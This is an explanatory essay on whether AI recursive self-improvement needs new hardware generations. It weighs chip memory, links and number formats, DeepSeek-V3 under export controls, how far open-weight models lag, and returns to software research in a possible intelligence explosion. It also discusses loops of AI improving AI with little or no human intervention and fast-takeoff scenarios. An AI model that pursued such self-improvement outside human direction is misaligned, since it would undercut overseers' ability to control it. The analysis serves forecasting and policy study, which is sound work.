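# Whether AI self-improvement depends on new generations of hardware, and what only scaling can reveal

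## What it would mean for self-improvement to depend on a hardware generation

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do more or better research. The loop runs on computer chips, and each generation of chips differs from the last in what it can do and what it costs. It is an open question whether the loop could start, or speed up, only on a particular generation of chips or above a particular amount of computation, and whether anyone could know this before building at that scale.

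If self-improvement needs chips that few developers own, or that nobody has made yet, AI progress may be slower until those chips are available, because better software alone would not start the loop. Progress may then be more sudden, because ideas that needed the hardware could all take effect within months of its arrival, though only for those who had bought it. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Forethought, 2025) estimates that training a new leading model takes about three months, bringing new chip technology into factories and producing a stock of chips takes many months, and building new factories takes years.

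Those alternatives also differ in who would hold power. If software is enough, Forethought expects power to concentrate among the owners of existing chips and algorithms, most likely in the United States. If chips also have to improve, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands gain influence through their part in the supply chain. A dependence on new hardware would therefore reduce the number of developers who could run the self-improvement loop, while increasing the number of countries that could delay it.

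### The loop from 1965 to the present

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), spells out the repetition that Good left implicit, in which one system creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better at AI research than its maker.

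"Unquestionably" is too strong. Designing machines may have steeply diminishing returns, as chess does, according to a post from CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy. If intelligence grows at a rate proportional only to its own logarithm, after a time T it has grown roughly as T log T, barely faster than a straight line. A self-improvement loop can therefore exist without an explosion, whatever hardware it runs on.

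Good thought it fairly probable that an ultraintelligent machine "will need to be ultraparallel", meaning that it would have to do a vast number of calculations at once, even though computers might send pulses a million times faster than the brain. He also thought such a machine more likely than not before the end of the twentieth century. The century ended without one, but that does not show whether hardware or methods were the obstacle, since the period lacked both the necessary hardware and the necessary methods.

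AI already does part of the daily work of improving AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Alan Chan, Christoph Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites a broader measure from Anthropic, in which the share of research and development work that AI did on its own, with people supervising only at a high level, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August. *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, Axios, 2026) quotes an OpenAI employee as saying that the company has largely automated the training of experimental models, with people directing the experiments and AI systems running them.

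According to the *Technical primer* from the UK's AI Security Institute, people still choose the research priorities and judge the results. The institute reserves the phrase "recursive self-improvement" for a loop that needs no human intervention. Ord applies it to the whole range, from AI that helps a little to AI that does everything, and includes loops whose gains soon fizzle out. Ord's wider sense suits a question about hardware better, because the chips that let a loop begin may not be enough to let it run without people. Anthropic attaches a similar condition to its forecast, writing that the present trend leads to an AI that can design its successor, "given enough compute".

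### Compute, loss and takeoff

Compute is the amount of calculation available or used. Engineers usually count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. A chip that can do 10^15 FLOP a second performs about 8.6 × 10^19 in a day.

Training compute is the compute a developer uses to produce one finished model. Ten thousand such chips running at full capacity for 100 days would supply about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Experimental compute is the compute a laboratory uses to test research ideas, as opposed to final training runs or serving users. For example, a team uses experimental compute when it trains fifty small models to choose between two ways of ordering the data, then discards them all. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a finding by the research group Epoch AI that most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments.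 A laboratory can therefore have enough chips to train its next model but too few to run the experiments needed to work out how to make the one after it.

A hardware generation is a family of AI chips and the systems around them, differing from the last in speed, memory, links between chips, number formats and cost. For example, a new generation's chips might calculate twice as fast as the last and hold three times as much data. The extra speed would only add compute, but the extra memory might let a developer run a model that did not fit before.

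Language models first learn by predicting text, in a stage called pretraining. Pretraining loss, also known as log-perplexity, measures a model's average error in predicting text held back from that training, so lower is better. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. A model that always gave the correct continuation a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one quarter would give a loss of 1.39. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes that AI developers use this loss as a common measure. A summary of that post, overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), gives OpenAI's figures on its main test data as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4.

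A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss to a model's size, its data or its training compute. One simple form is L = L₀ × (C/C₀)^−b, where C is training compute, L₀ is the loss at some reference amount C₀, and b determines how steeply loss falls. Suppose b is about 0.046, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by a tenth. A model with a loss of 1.00 at 10^24 FLOP would then reach 0.90 at 10^25 and 0.81 at 10^26. A developer who had measured the first two losses could forecast the third before training that model. But the formula describes one training method, and a better method may follow a different curve.

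Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly matching human researchers to far exceeding them. An abrupt takeoff is popularly called "fast takeoff" or "FOOM" (introduction to Naam's sceptical essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, 2026). In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), Mikhail Burtsev of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences built a simple model of AI self-improvement. Getting from artificial general intelligence to superintelligence in the model took 72 years without any feedback from AI to AI research, and less than half a year with the strongest feedback Burtsev tried. Burtsev chose the numbers to show how the model behaves and does not offer them as forecasts.

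### Quantity, type and discovery

The claim that self-improvement needs new chips can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

The quantity claim is that the loop sustains itself only above some amount of compute, which a new generation makes affordable. Suppose the amount is a training run of 10^28 FLOP. If a dollar buys 10^18 FLOP on old chips, the run costs $10 billion; on chips that deliver four times as much per dollar, it costs $2.5 billion. The new chips matter here only for their price and electricity use, and a government willing to pay the $10 billion could do the run on old chips without waiting. The threshold can also fall as software improves. For one of its estimates, Forethought assumes that the first AI to match top human experts takes 10^29 FLOP to train, and that a human learns with about 10^24. If that comparison is roughly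 right, better software could cut the requirement many thousandfold. A quantity claim is therefore incomplete unless the assumed algorithms are specified.

According to the type claim, some training or deployment works only on chips with certain features, such as enough memory or fast enough links to their neighbours, and adding more chips without those features would not help. Anthropic lists interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between chips, among the things that might limit AI progress. Taken literally, the type claim is nearly always false, because any general-purpose computer with enough storage can eventually carry out any calculation. But the wrong chips can make a training run too slow to be worth starting. If they slowed a three-month run by a factor of a hundred, it would take 25 years.

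The discovery claim is that researchers can find the methods that drive self-improvement only by running experiments at large scale. A laboratory with small machines might discard a technique that looks useless in a small model but would prove valuable in a very large one. Some techniques also do well in small models but fail in larger ones. Anthropic gave AI agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's best, while two human researchers had closed about 23%. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models. Chan and colleagues consider the general question unsettled. They write that small experiments may reveal little about what works at the frontier, but that researchers can already extrapolate from very small scales in some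 cases, and further research might improve the extrapolation.

One of these claims can be true when another is false. Enough old chips could meet a quantity threshold and still lack the memory that a type claim requires. The discovery claim could hold even if the self-improvement loop itself ran on modest machines, because one laboratory might need a giant cluster to find the method, while a rival that read about it could then use it without one. The discovery claim is also the only one of the three that, if true, could not be confirmed by experiment without the hardware.

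### How strong the dependence is

Each claim also comes in three strengths. The strongest is strict necessity, which means that there is no self-sustaining loop without the new hardware, however long anyone waits and however much older equipment they assemble. A weaker claim is that the hardware limits speed, so the loop runs without it but more slowly. The weakest is that the hardware is only convenient, so older hardware does the same work at the same pace but requires more money, electricity or engineering effort.

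Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed a test for this kind of dependence in the 2008 essay *Sustained Strong Recursion*. People had told Yudkowsky that chip progress was already recursive because engineers use computers to design the next computers. Yudkowsky asked readers to suppose that Intel's engineers had only the computers of 1998, and to consider what would happen to the next generation of chips. The test is how long those chips would be delayed, because engineers may use new computers without depending on them.

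Burtsev's model distinguishes precisely between hardware that self-improvement needs and hardware that only speeds it up. Whether the self-improvement loop amplifies itself depends on the ratio R = χa/σ, where a is how much a gain in AI's research ability raises the productivity of later research, χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing, training and deployment, and σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. A small gain grows from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1 and fades if R is below 1. Extra compute raises the overall rate of research, which is not part of R, so in the basic model it speeds up progress without determining whether the loop sustains itself. But Burtsev allows that compute can also increase a, and that it can increase χ, for instance if a shortage of chips had left AI-generated ideas untested. If scarce chips held a laboratory's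 R just below 1, the loop would need more hardware to sustain itself.

Burtsev also treats chips as a ceiling on what anyone can deploy. How much they matter depends on the ratio of the compute the world has to the compute it needs when software first reaches the general-intelligence mark. If the ratio is eight, hardware is never a constraint. If it is two, hardware lengthens the passage from general intelligence to superintelligence. If it is three quarters, hardware delays both general intelligence and superintelligence, though at the growth in compute that Burtsev assumes, the initial shortfall closes in a little over a year.

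A limit on speed is easy to miss while AI progress is accelerating. The blogger Linch (2026) points out in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that AI assistance speeds up research but does not by itself supply more chips, and every experiment draws on the same limited compute. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's safety policy counts acceleration as dramatic only if the pace of progress doubles and the doubling is plausibly due to AI's own contribution, rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

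It is hard to tell from outside how strongly self-improvement depends on new hardware. Suppose one laboratory owns 10,000 new chips and completes a turn of the loop, from a better AI to the next better AI, every three months. A second laboratory owns 10,000 chips of the previous generation, each a quarter as fast. It could complete a turn in a year, but its backers give up. An observer would see that the only laboratory with a working loop has new chips and might conclude that new chips are necessary.

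Suppose the second laboratory can buy more of the old chips, and the work divides evenly among them. With 40,000, it matches its rival's three months, and the new chips were only a convenience. If its power supply can support only 20,000, a turn takes six months, and the new chips mattered for speed. But if the model needs more memory than any linked group of old chips can offer, and no redesign solves the problem, then even 400,000 would not be enough, and the observer was right. The original facts are consistent with all three cases. To tell which one applies, we need to know how many older chips a laboratory could get and whether adding them helps.

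Most positions on this question fall under one of three views. The first is that self-improvement cannot start or continue until a certain generation of chips is available. The second, which Eth and Davidson (2025) consider in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, is that software gains could be enough to keep AI progress accelerating on a fixed stock of chips, as long as research effort keeps yielding large enough returns. The third is that self-improvement can run on the chips laboratories already have, but the supply of compute determines how fast it proceeds.

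## The view that newer chips are a prerequisite

The case for a hardware prerequisite depends on how a self-improving system would spend its time. Such a system has to run thousands of copies of a very large model quickly on long research tasks, then train the model on what those copies produced. Newer chips speed up all of these steps, some far more than others.

### What changes between generations

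Most AI work runs on GPUs, chips that do many simple calculations at once. Each GPU has its own memory, and manufacturers join several GPUs with very fast links so that they can work almost as one machine. Data that leaves this linked group travels over a slower network. In NVIDIA's H100 servers, which Meta and others used to train the leading models of 2024, a linked group has eight chips. The next generation, the GB200 NVL72, links 72 chips in one rack. Its successor, the Vera Rubin NVL72, also links 72 and is now shipping. Each Rubin chip has a link speed of 3 terabytes a second inside the rack and 0.45 terabytes a second outside it, so the links inside are nearly seven times as fast.

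Newer chips also support number formats with fewer bits. A computer can store each of a model's parameters, the numbers it learns in training, in 16, 8 or 4 bits. Using fewer bits saves memory, reduces data movement and speeds up calculation. However, 16 bits allow 65,536 different values and 4 bits allow only 16, so low precision can damage training unless engineers rescale the numbers carefully. A Rubin chip does 4 × 10^15 operations a second when training at 16 bits, 17.5 × 10^15 at 8 bits and 35 × 10^15 at 4 bits. An H100 does about 1 × 10^15 at 16 bits and 2 × 10^15 at 8 bits, and has no 4-bit floating-point format. A developer who can train only at 16 bits therefore gets about four times the speed of an H100 from a Rubin chip. Getting most of the advertised gain also requires solving the software problem of training at 4 bits.

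The gains in performance per dollar are smaller. According to Epoch AI, a dollar spent on GB200 systems in late 2025 bought 1.76 times as much computing performance as a dollar spent on H100-class chips, and a dollar spent on the GB300, an updated GB200 with more memory, bought 2.33 times as much. Google's TPU v6e, which came out in 2024, provided more performance per dollar than either, at 5.88 times the H100-class level.

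Calculation speed is a poor guide to how well a chip runs a finished model, because the chip often has to wait for data from memory or from other chips. Li (2026) therefore also compares chips on memory and communication in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit calculation grew 2.6-fold.

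### A model of 2.8 trillion parameters on three systems

Shen (2026) reported in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* that Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At 8 bits (one byte) per parameter, a model of that size takes up 2.8 TB before it processes any input.

The table compares three systems. The GB200's memory figure comes from TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen Vera Rubin NVL576 AI server*, and its speed figures come from CUDO Compute's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin*. The other figures are NVIDIA's. The last row gives the time that 72 chips of each kind (nine servers for the H100) would need to read all the parameters from memory once.

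| | H100 server | GB200 NVL72 | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in one linked group | 8 | 72 | 72 |
| Memory per chip | 80 GB | 192 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory in the group | 0.64 TB | 13.8 TB | 20.7 TB |
| Does the model fit? | No; it needs five servers | Yes, with 11 TB to spare | Yes, with 17.9 TB to spare |
| Link speed per chip inside the group | 0.9 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s | 3 TB/s |
| Memory speed per chip | 3.35 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s |
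| Time for 72 chips to read the model once | 11.6 ms | 4.9 ms | 2.0 ms |

Reading time matters because a model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A system that serves many requests together uses nearly all the parameters at every step, so it has to read almost the whole model before it can add one token to each response. That limits the H100s to about 86 tokens a second per request, the GB200 rack to about 206, and the Vera Rubin rack to about 500.

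These limits overstate the speed of the H100s, because they leave out the traffic between servers. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek calculated how long that traffic takes for its own model. The model is a mixture of experts, which means it has many sub-networks and sends each token to only a few of them, which may be on other chips. DeepSeek assumed that each chip handles 32 tokens at a time and sends each one to nine experts. A token travels as about 7,000 numbers, at one byte each on the way out and two on the way back, so one exchange moves about 6 megabytes. This takes 121 microseconds over a network link carrying 50 GB a second. With two exchanges in each of the model's 61 layers, the total is 14.8 milliseconds per token, or at most 67 tokens a second. Over the links inside a GB200 rack, which carry 900 GB a second in each direction, the same traffic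 would allow about 1,200 tokens a second.

A model that does not fit in one linked group of chips still runs, though up to 18 times slower if communication is the bottleneck. At 67 tokens a second, a single agent would generate 5.8 million tokens a day.

Spare memory is at least as important to a laboratory that wants to run many agents. While an agent works, the chips store intermediate results for every token it has read or written, to avoid recalculating them. This store grows with the agent's text. In the coding and office tasks that NVIDIA (2026) describes, the median agent's text grows from about 30,000 tokens at its first response to about 200,000 by its three-hundredth. If each agent's store takes 10 GB, five H100 servers have room for 40 agents in the 0.4 TB left after loading the model. A GB200 rack has room for 1,100 agents and a Vera Rubin rack for 1,790. Nine H100 servers, which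 together have as many chips as one rack, have room for about 300.

### Reinforcement learning and research agents

Developers now follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The model often has to generate a great deal of text for each problem. Vladimir Nesov, a writer on AI scaling, argued in 2025 that racks such as the GB200 NVL72 would therefore improve the efficiency of reinforcement learning more than that of pretraining. In pretraining, the model processes whole passages at once, and engineers can keep the chips calculating on one batch while the data for another is in transit. When a model generates text, it has to finish each token before starting the next.

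Results from MLPerf, an industry benchmark, fit Nesov's argument. Koparkar (2026) reports in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* that a Vera Rubin system trained models up to twice as fast per chip as a GB300 system. When running Kimi K3 as an agent, it generated more than ten times as much text per watt. In that agent test, 32 Rubin chips produced 41,414 tokens a second and 48 GB300 chips produced 2,210, which works out to a 28-fold difference per chip.

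The size of that gap depends partly on how NVIDIA compared the two systems. It set a minimum speed of 50 tokens a second for each user, at which the GB300 system could handle only 48 requests at once and the Vera Rubin system 1,024. At a slower minimum speed, the GB300 system could probably have handled many more. The Vera Rubin result was also provisional when NVIDIA published it. Three months earlier, Koparkar (2026) had put the advantage at 30-fold in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, based on NVIDIA's own measurements, so the figure depends on the task and the settings.

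The previous step between generations was large too. Mujtaba reports in *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* that GB300 systems scored 20 times as high as the H100's generation on a test of AI agents. The test, from Artificial Analysis, measures how many agents a system can run at once per megawatt without any of them becoming too slow. According to a post on the forum SemiWiki, the rack's advantage over older servers comes from its fast internal links and shrinks when a job fits within eight chips, which supports the claim about hardware type.

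The view is most persuasive when electricity is scarce. At the rates in the MLPerf agent test, 100 megawatts would run about 80,000 copies of Kimi K3 on GB300 systems and about a million on Vera Rubin. If the self-improvement loop requires a million agents at that speed, a laboratory with GB300 systems would need 1.3 gigawatts. Few laboratories could obtain that much power, and the rest would in practice need the new chips.

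However, this is a claim about quantity, and it depends on the self-improvement loop needing a million agents rather than 80,000. Neither the specifications nor the benchmarks give a reason to believe that it does. Training supports the view less. In the same round of MLPerf, NVIDIA cut the time to train on one test from 16 minutes to about four by using 1,024 chips instead of 256, so the work divided almost perfectly. Work that divides this well can also be spread across a larger number of older chips. The largest entries in that round, with 10,240 chips each, used GB300 and GB200 systems.

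Nesov's argument also implies that some of the benefit of newer chips comes only once. Nesov thought AI systems had been improving unusually fast because spending on reinforcement learning was catching up with spending on pretraining. Nesov estimated that if this catching up ended soon, it would have moved the longer trend forward by less than a year. More efficient hardware would have helped developers catch up sooner, but it would not have made progress permanently faster.

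### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, gave a different reason to think that chips determine what AI research can achieve. She argued that a research idea often wins because it suits the hardware and software of its day, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Researchers had most of the components of deep neural networks by the end of the 1980s, but the networks became dominant only after people began to run them on GPUs, chips designed for video games that happened to be good at multiplying large tables of numbers.

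Hooker gives an example of how the right chip can reduce the amount of hardware a task needs. In 2012 Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another team reported doing the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

If the same thing is happening now, the idea that self-improvement needs might already exist but perform poorly on today's chips. Hooker discusses capsule networks, a 2017 proposal for recognising objects from the arrangement of their parts. They ran slowly because their calculations did not break down into the large matrix multiplications that GPUs do well. Researchers drop such ideas early, so nobody learns how well they would have worked on suitable hardware. This makes the hardware lottery the hardest part of the prerequisite view to refute.

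Yet the cat network is also evidence that newer chips aren't strictly necessary, because it was first trained on 16,000 older cores. Hooker's history is also mainly about changes from one kind of chip to another, whereas each new generation of GPU mostly does more of the same operations as the last. A Rubin chip will help ideas that have already succeeded, but it won't make an idea practical if it fits badly with matrix multiplication. The 72-chip rack may be a partial exception, because it favours mixtures of experts with many more sub-networks than eight chips can hold.

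FlashAttention, published by Tri Dao and colleagues in 2022, shows that a method can depend on a kind of chip without depending on scale. Attention is the step in which a language model compares each token with the others. Comparing 10,000 tokens produces a table of 100 million scores, which the usual program wrote to the GPU's main memory and then read back. FlashAttention divides the work into blocks that fit in the small, much faster memory inside the GPU's processor, and it keeps running totals so that it never has to write out the full table. The answer is mathematically the same, and training GPT-2, a small language model, became up to three times as fast.

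FlashAttention exploits a gap in speed between two kinds of memory, and it needs new engineering for each generation of chips. Dao and colleagues reported in 2024 that the second version used only 35% of an H100's calculating speed, while a third version, written for that chip, reached 75%. But anyone with a single suitable GPU could have discovered the method. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes tests at the University of Chicago's XLab in which FlashAttention and two other techniques together made a 165-million-parameter model learn as if it had 3.5 times the compute. A discovery can therefore require the right kind of chip but only a few of them, in which case a chip shortage would not prevent it.

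### DeepSeek-V3

If newer chips are a prerequisite, developers who cannot get them should stall. United States export controls have provided a rough test. In October 2022 the government barred American firms from selling China chips that combined high calculating speed with fast links. NVIDIA responded with the H800, which matches the H100's speed in 8-bit and 16-bit calculations but has a link speed of 400 GB a second instead of 900. New rules stopped sales of the H800 a year later, but by then DeepSeek had a stock of them.

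DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. It has 671 billion parameters, but as a mixture of experts it uses only about 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 H800 chips, using 2.788 million chip-hours over about eight weeks. At DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the run cost $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and failed experiments.

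At 8 bits per parameter the model takes up 671 GB, slightly more than the 640 GB in an eight-chip server, so it did not fit in one linked group. DeepSeek worked around this at every level of the design:

- It allowed each token to visit experts on at most four servers, which limited traffic over the slow network.
- It set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on every chip to manage communication, and scheduled the work so that calculation and data transfer overlapped.
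- It did most of the arithmetic at 8 bits and kept the sensitive parts at higher precision.
- It compressed the intermediate results that attention stores for each token, a technique called multi-head latent attention, so that long texts needed less memory.

Josephson notes that Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, took 30.84 million hours on H100s to train, 11 times as many chip-hours as DeepSeek-V3. Most of the difference comes from DeepSeek-V3's mixture of experts, which uses only some of the model's parameters for each token, rather than from clever methods that made up for worse chips. Llama uses all of its parameters for every token. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per token for each parameter in use, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3 and 3.8 × 10^25 for Llama. That ratio is 11.5, almost the same as the ratio of chip-hours.

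By the same calculation, each H800 did about as much useful arithmetic per hour as each of Meta's H100s, with less than half the link speed. DeepSeek had the advantage of 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles a chip's top speed compared with the 16-bit arithmetic Meta used. Slow links may have offset some of that advantage, but they did not stop the run or make it impractical. For a model of this size, then, the type claim fails with respect to links.

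The case for newer chips is stronger on number formats. The H800 belongs to the same generation as the H100, the first from NVIDIA with 8-bit floating-point arithmetic. On the previous generation, DeepSeek would have had to train at 16 bits, with twice the memory and data traffic. DeepSeek-V3 is good evidence that a laboratory can do without one feature of a generation, but little evidence that it can do without the whole generation.

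DeepSeek-V3 was also not a leading model at the time. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which compares models on an index of test scores, finds that it matched Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus 9.8 months later, the widest gap for any record-setting open model. A month later DeepSeek released R1, made by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-V3. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts R1's gap on a similar index at 130 days. DeepSeek later said that it had used 512 H800s for this stage. Reinforcement learning on a large model, the step that should benefit most from 72-chip racks, began to produce gains in China without them.

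### Training on Chinese chips

Chinese developers have also trained models on Chinese chips, though much of the evidence comes from the firms that make or sell the chips. Huawei reported in 2025 that it had trained Pangu Ultra MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 of its own Ascend chips. The chips ran at 30% of their theoretical speed, and Huawei described the model as comparable to DeepSeek-R1.

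DeepSeek had a worse experience. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that the company had tried to train R1's successor on Ascend chips but met persistent technical problems, even with Huawei's engineers on site. It then went back to NVIDIA chips for training and used the Ascends only to run the finished model, according to the report. The two accounts are compatible because Huawei designed Pangu around the Ascend, while DeepSeek was moving methods it had tuned for NVIDIA's hardware.

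Huawei also makes up for weak individual chips by linking many of them together. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascends in one group with optical cables. With 128 GB on each chip, the group holds about 49 TB, more than twice as much as a Vera Rubin rack, and the 2.8-trillion-parameter model would fit easily. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that the system calculates about 1.7 times as fast as a GB200 rack at 16 bits while using roughly four times the electricity. A developer with enough electricity can thus buy the memory and links without having the most advanced chips, so what seemed to require a particular type of chip is again a matter of cost.

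### How far behind restricted developers are

Most of the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, come from Chinese laboratories. The lag between these models and the best closed models therefore roughly measures how much restricted access to chips slows developers down. China has received about 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022 and the United States 72%, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

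The lag is short for such a large difference. Raschka measures it as the number of days since a public closed model first reached the open-weight model's score on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, up from 64 when Moonshot released the weights a month earlier. Using a different index, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026.

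The gap is wider in cybersecurity. In October, Lee and Barry (2026) found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute measured earlier models with its own tests and, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

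Developers with restricted access to the newest chips have reached one level of ability after another, a few months late each time. If any of those levels had required the newest chips, these developers should have stopped short of it. This suggests that lacking the chips slows progress but doesn't prevent it, at least for the abilities these indexes measure.

One weakness in the inference is that the lag is not purely an effect of chips. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind by Raschka's measure, almost twice as far as Kimi, even though Amazon faces no export controls. Talent, strategy and the choice of what to release evidently matter a lot. Another weakness is that restricted developers have fewer chips as well as older ones, so even a lag caused entirely by hardware would not show whether the number of chips or their age was holding them back.

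The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the three-month figure may understate how far behind the followers are.

Some of the followers' ability may also come from the leaders' models. A developer can train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Anthropic made a similar accusation in February 2026 against DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, and reported more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If distillation explains much of how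 the followers caught up, older chips were enough only because other developers had already trained stronger models on newer chips.

The followers' chips are not always old. Export controls apply to where chips go, and Chinese companies have rented NVIDIA hardware in data centres abroad. Others have obtained it illegally. In December 2025, American prosecutors described a smuggling network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Unless we know which chips trained a model, we can't treat its score as a result for restricted hardware. The comparisons also leave out closed models that have not been released. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with such models, which would make the true lag longer.

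The largest difficulty is that catching up is different from leading. A follower knows that a goal is reachable, often knows roughly how to reach it, and can skip the experiments that failed. The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. Self-improvement at the frontier requires finding methods that nobody has yet shown to work, and success at following is weak evidence that older chips are enough for that.

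DeepSeek is the closest to a counterexample. It invented multi-head latent attention and was among the first to train a very large model mostly at 8 bits, using hardware that the United States had deliberately weakened. Both methods reduce the need for memory and communication, which were limited on its chips. A laboratory with plenty of new hardware would have had less reason to look for these methods.

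## The view that software gains suffice on fixed hardware

DeepSeek's inventions suggest that researchers can make progress without better chips, at least for a while. In March 2025, Eth and Davidson considered a more extreme case, in which the world's stock of chips stops growing on the day AI can do all AI research. They estimated a 30% to 60% probability that progress would then accelerate by itself, an outcome they call a software intelligence explosion.

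The fixed stock of chips still has to be large, because it must train the AI that does the research. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden assume that this training takes 10^28 FLOP. To finish it in 100 days, a developer would need about 1.2 million chips, each doing 10^15 FLOP a second. On the software view, then, self-improvement may need a minimum number of chips to start, but it doesn't need more or better chips after that.

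### From automated research to faster progress

"Software" here means every source of AI progress other than more compute, including algorithms, training data, fine-tuning and the tools built around a finished model.

The argument begins by assuming that AI has taken over every task in software research. Training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so the chips that trained it can run a great many copies. Chan and colleagues, including Eth and Davidson, estimate how many from OpenAI's capacity to generate about 10^13 tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI's chips could do the work of 20 million researchers. A tenfold error either way gives a range of 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ.

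That estimate assumes an expert-level AI needs about as much compute to run as today's models. Eth and Davidson point out that the first such systems might have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people.

These automated researchers then improve the software. They can make the model more efficient, so that the same chips run more copies, or more capable, so that each copy does better work. Either improvement speeds up research without new hardware.

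But improvements tend to get harder to find, which works against this. Eth and Davidson give the example of one AI researcher who writes one paper a month, in a field where the first two papers double efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress is slowing.

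But suppose the second doubling takes only three papers, and the number of papers needed keeps growing by half with each doubling. Two researchers finish the second doubling in a month and a half, and each later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. By this calculation, efficiency becomes infinite after eight months, though real software would reach some limit first.

### Returns to software research

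Eth and Davidson summarise this contest in the returns to software research, or r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. They count a gain in capability as a doubling if it helps research as much as running twice as many copies would.

The time each doubling takes follows from this definition. If each doubling of cumulative research produces r doublings of software efficiency, then cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) to double efficiency once. Each doubling of efficiency therefore requires 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the last. If the amount of research done each month rises in step with software efficiency, it is twice as high during the new doubling, which therefore takes 2^(1/r) / 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last.

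The table applies this formula to a case where the first doubling takes one month.

| r | Research needed, relative to the last doubling | Time needed, relative to the last doubling | Length of the tenth doubling | Total time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.38 | 1.19 | 4.8 months | 24.6 months |
| 1.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1 month | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 1.78 | 0.89 | 11 days | 6.3 months |
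| 3.0 | 1.26 | 0.63 | 11 hours | 2.7 months |

Every software doubling doubles the workforce, so whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on whether r is above or below 1. If r is above 1, the next doubling needs less than twice as much research, and the doubled workforce finishes it sooner than the last. If r is below 1, the next doubling needs more than twice as much research, so each doubling takes longer than the one before. Growth is steady and exponential only if r is exactly 1.

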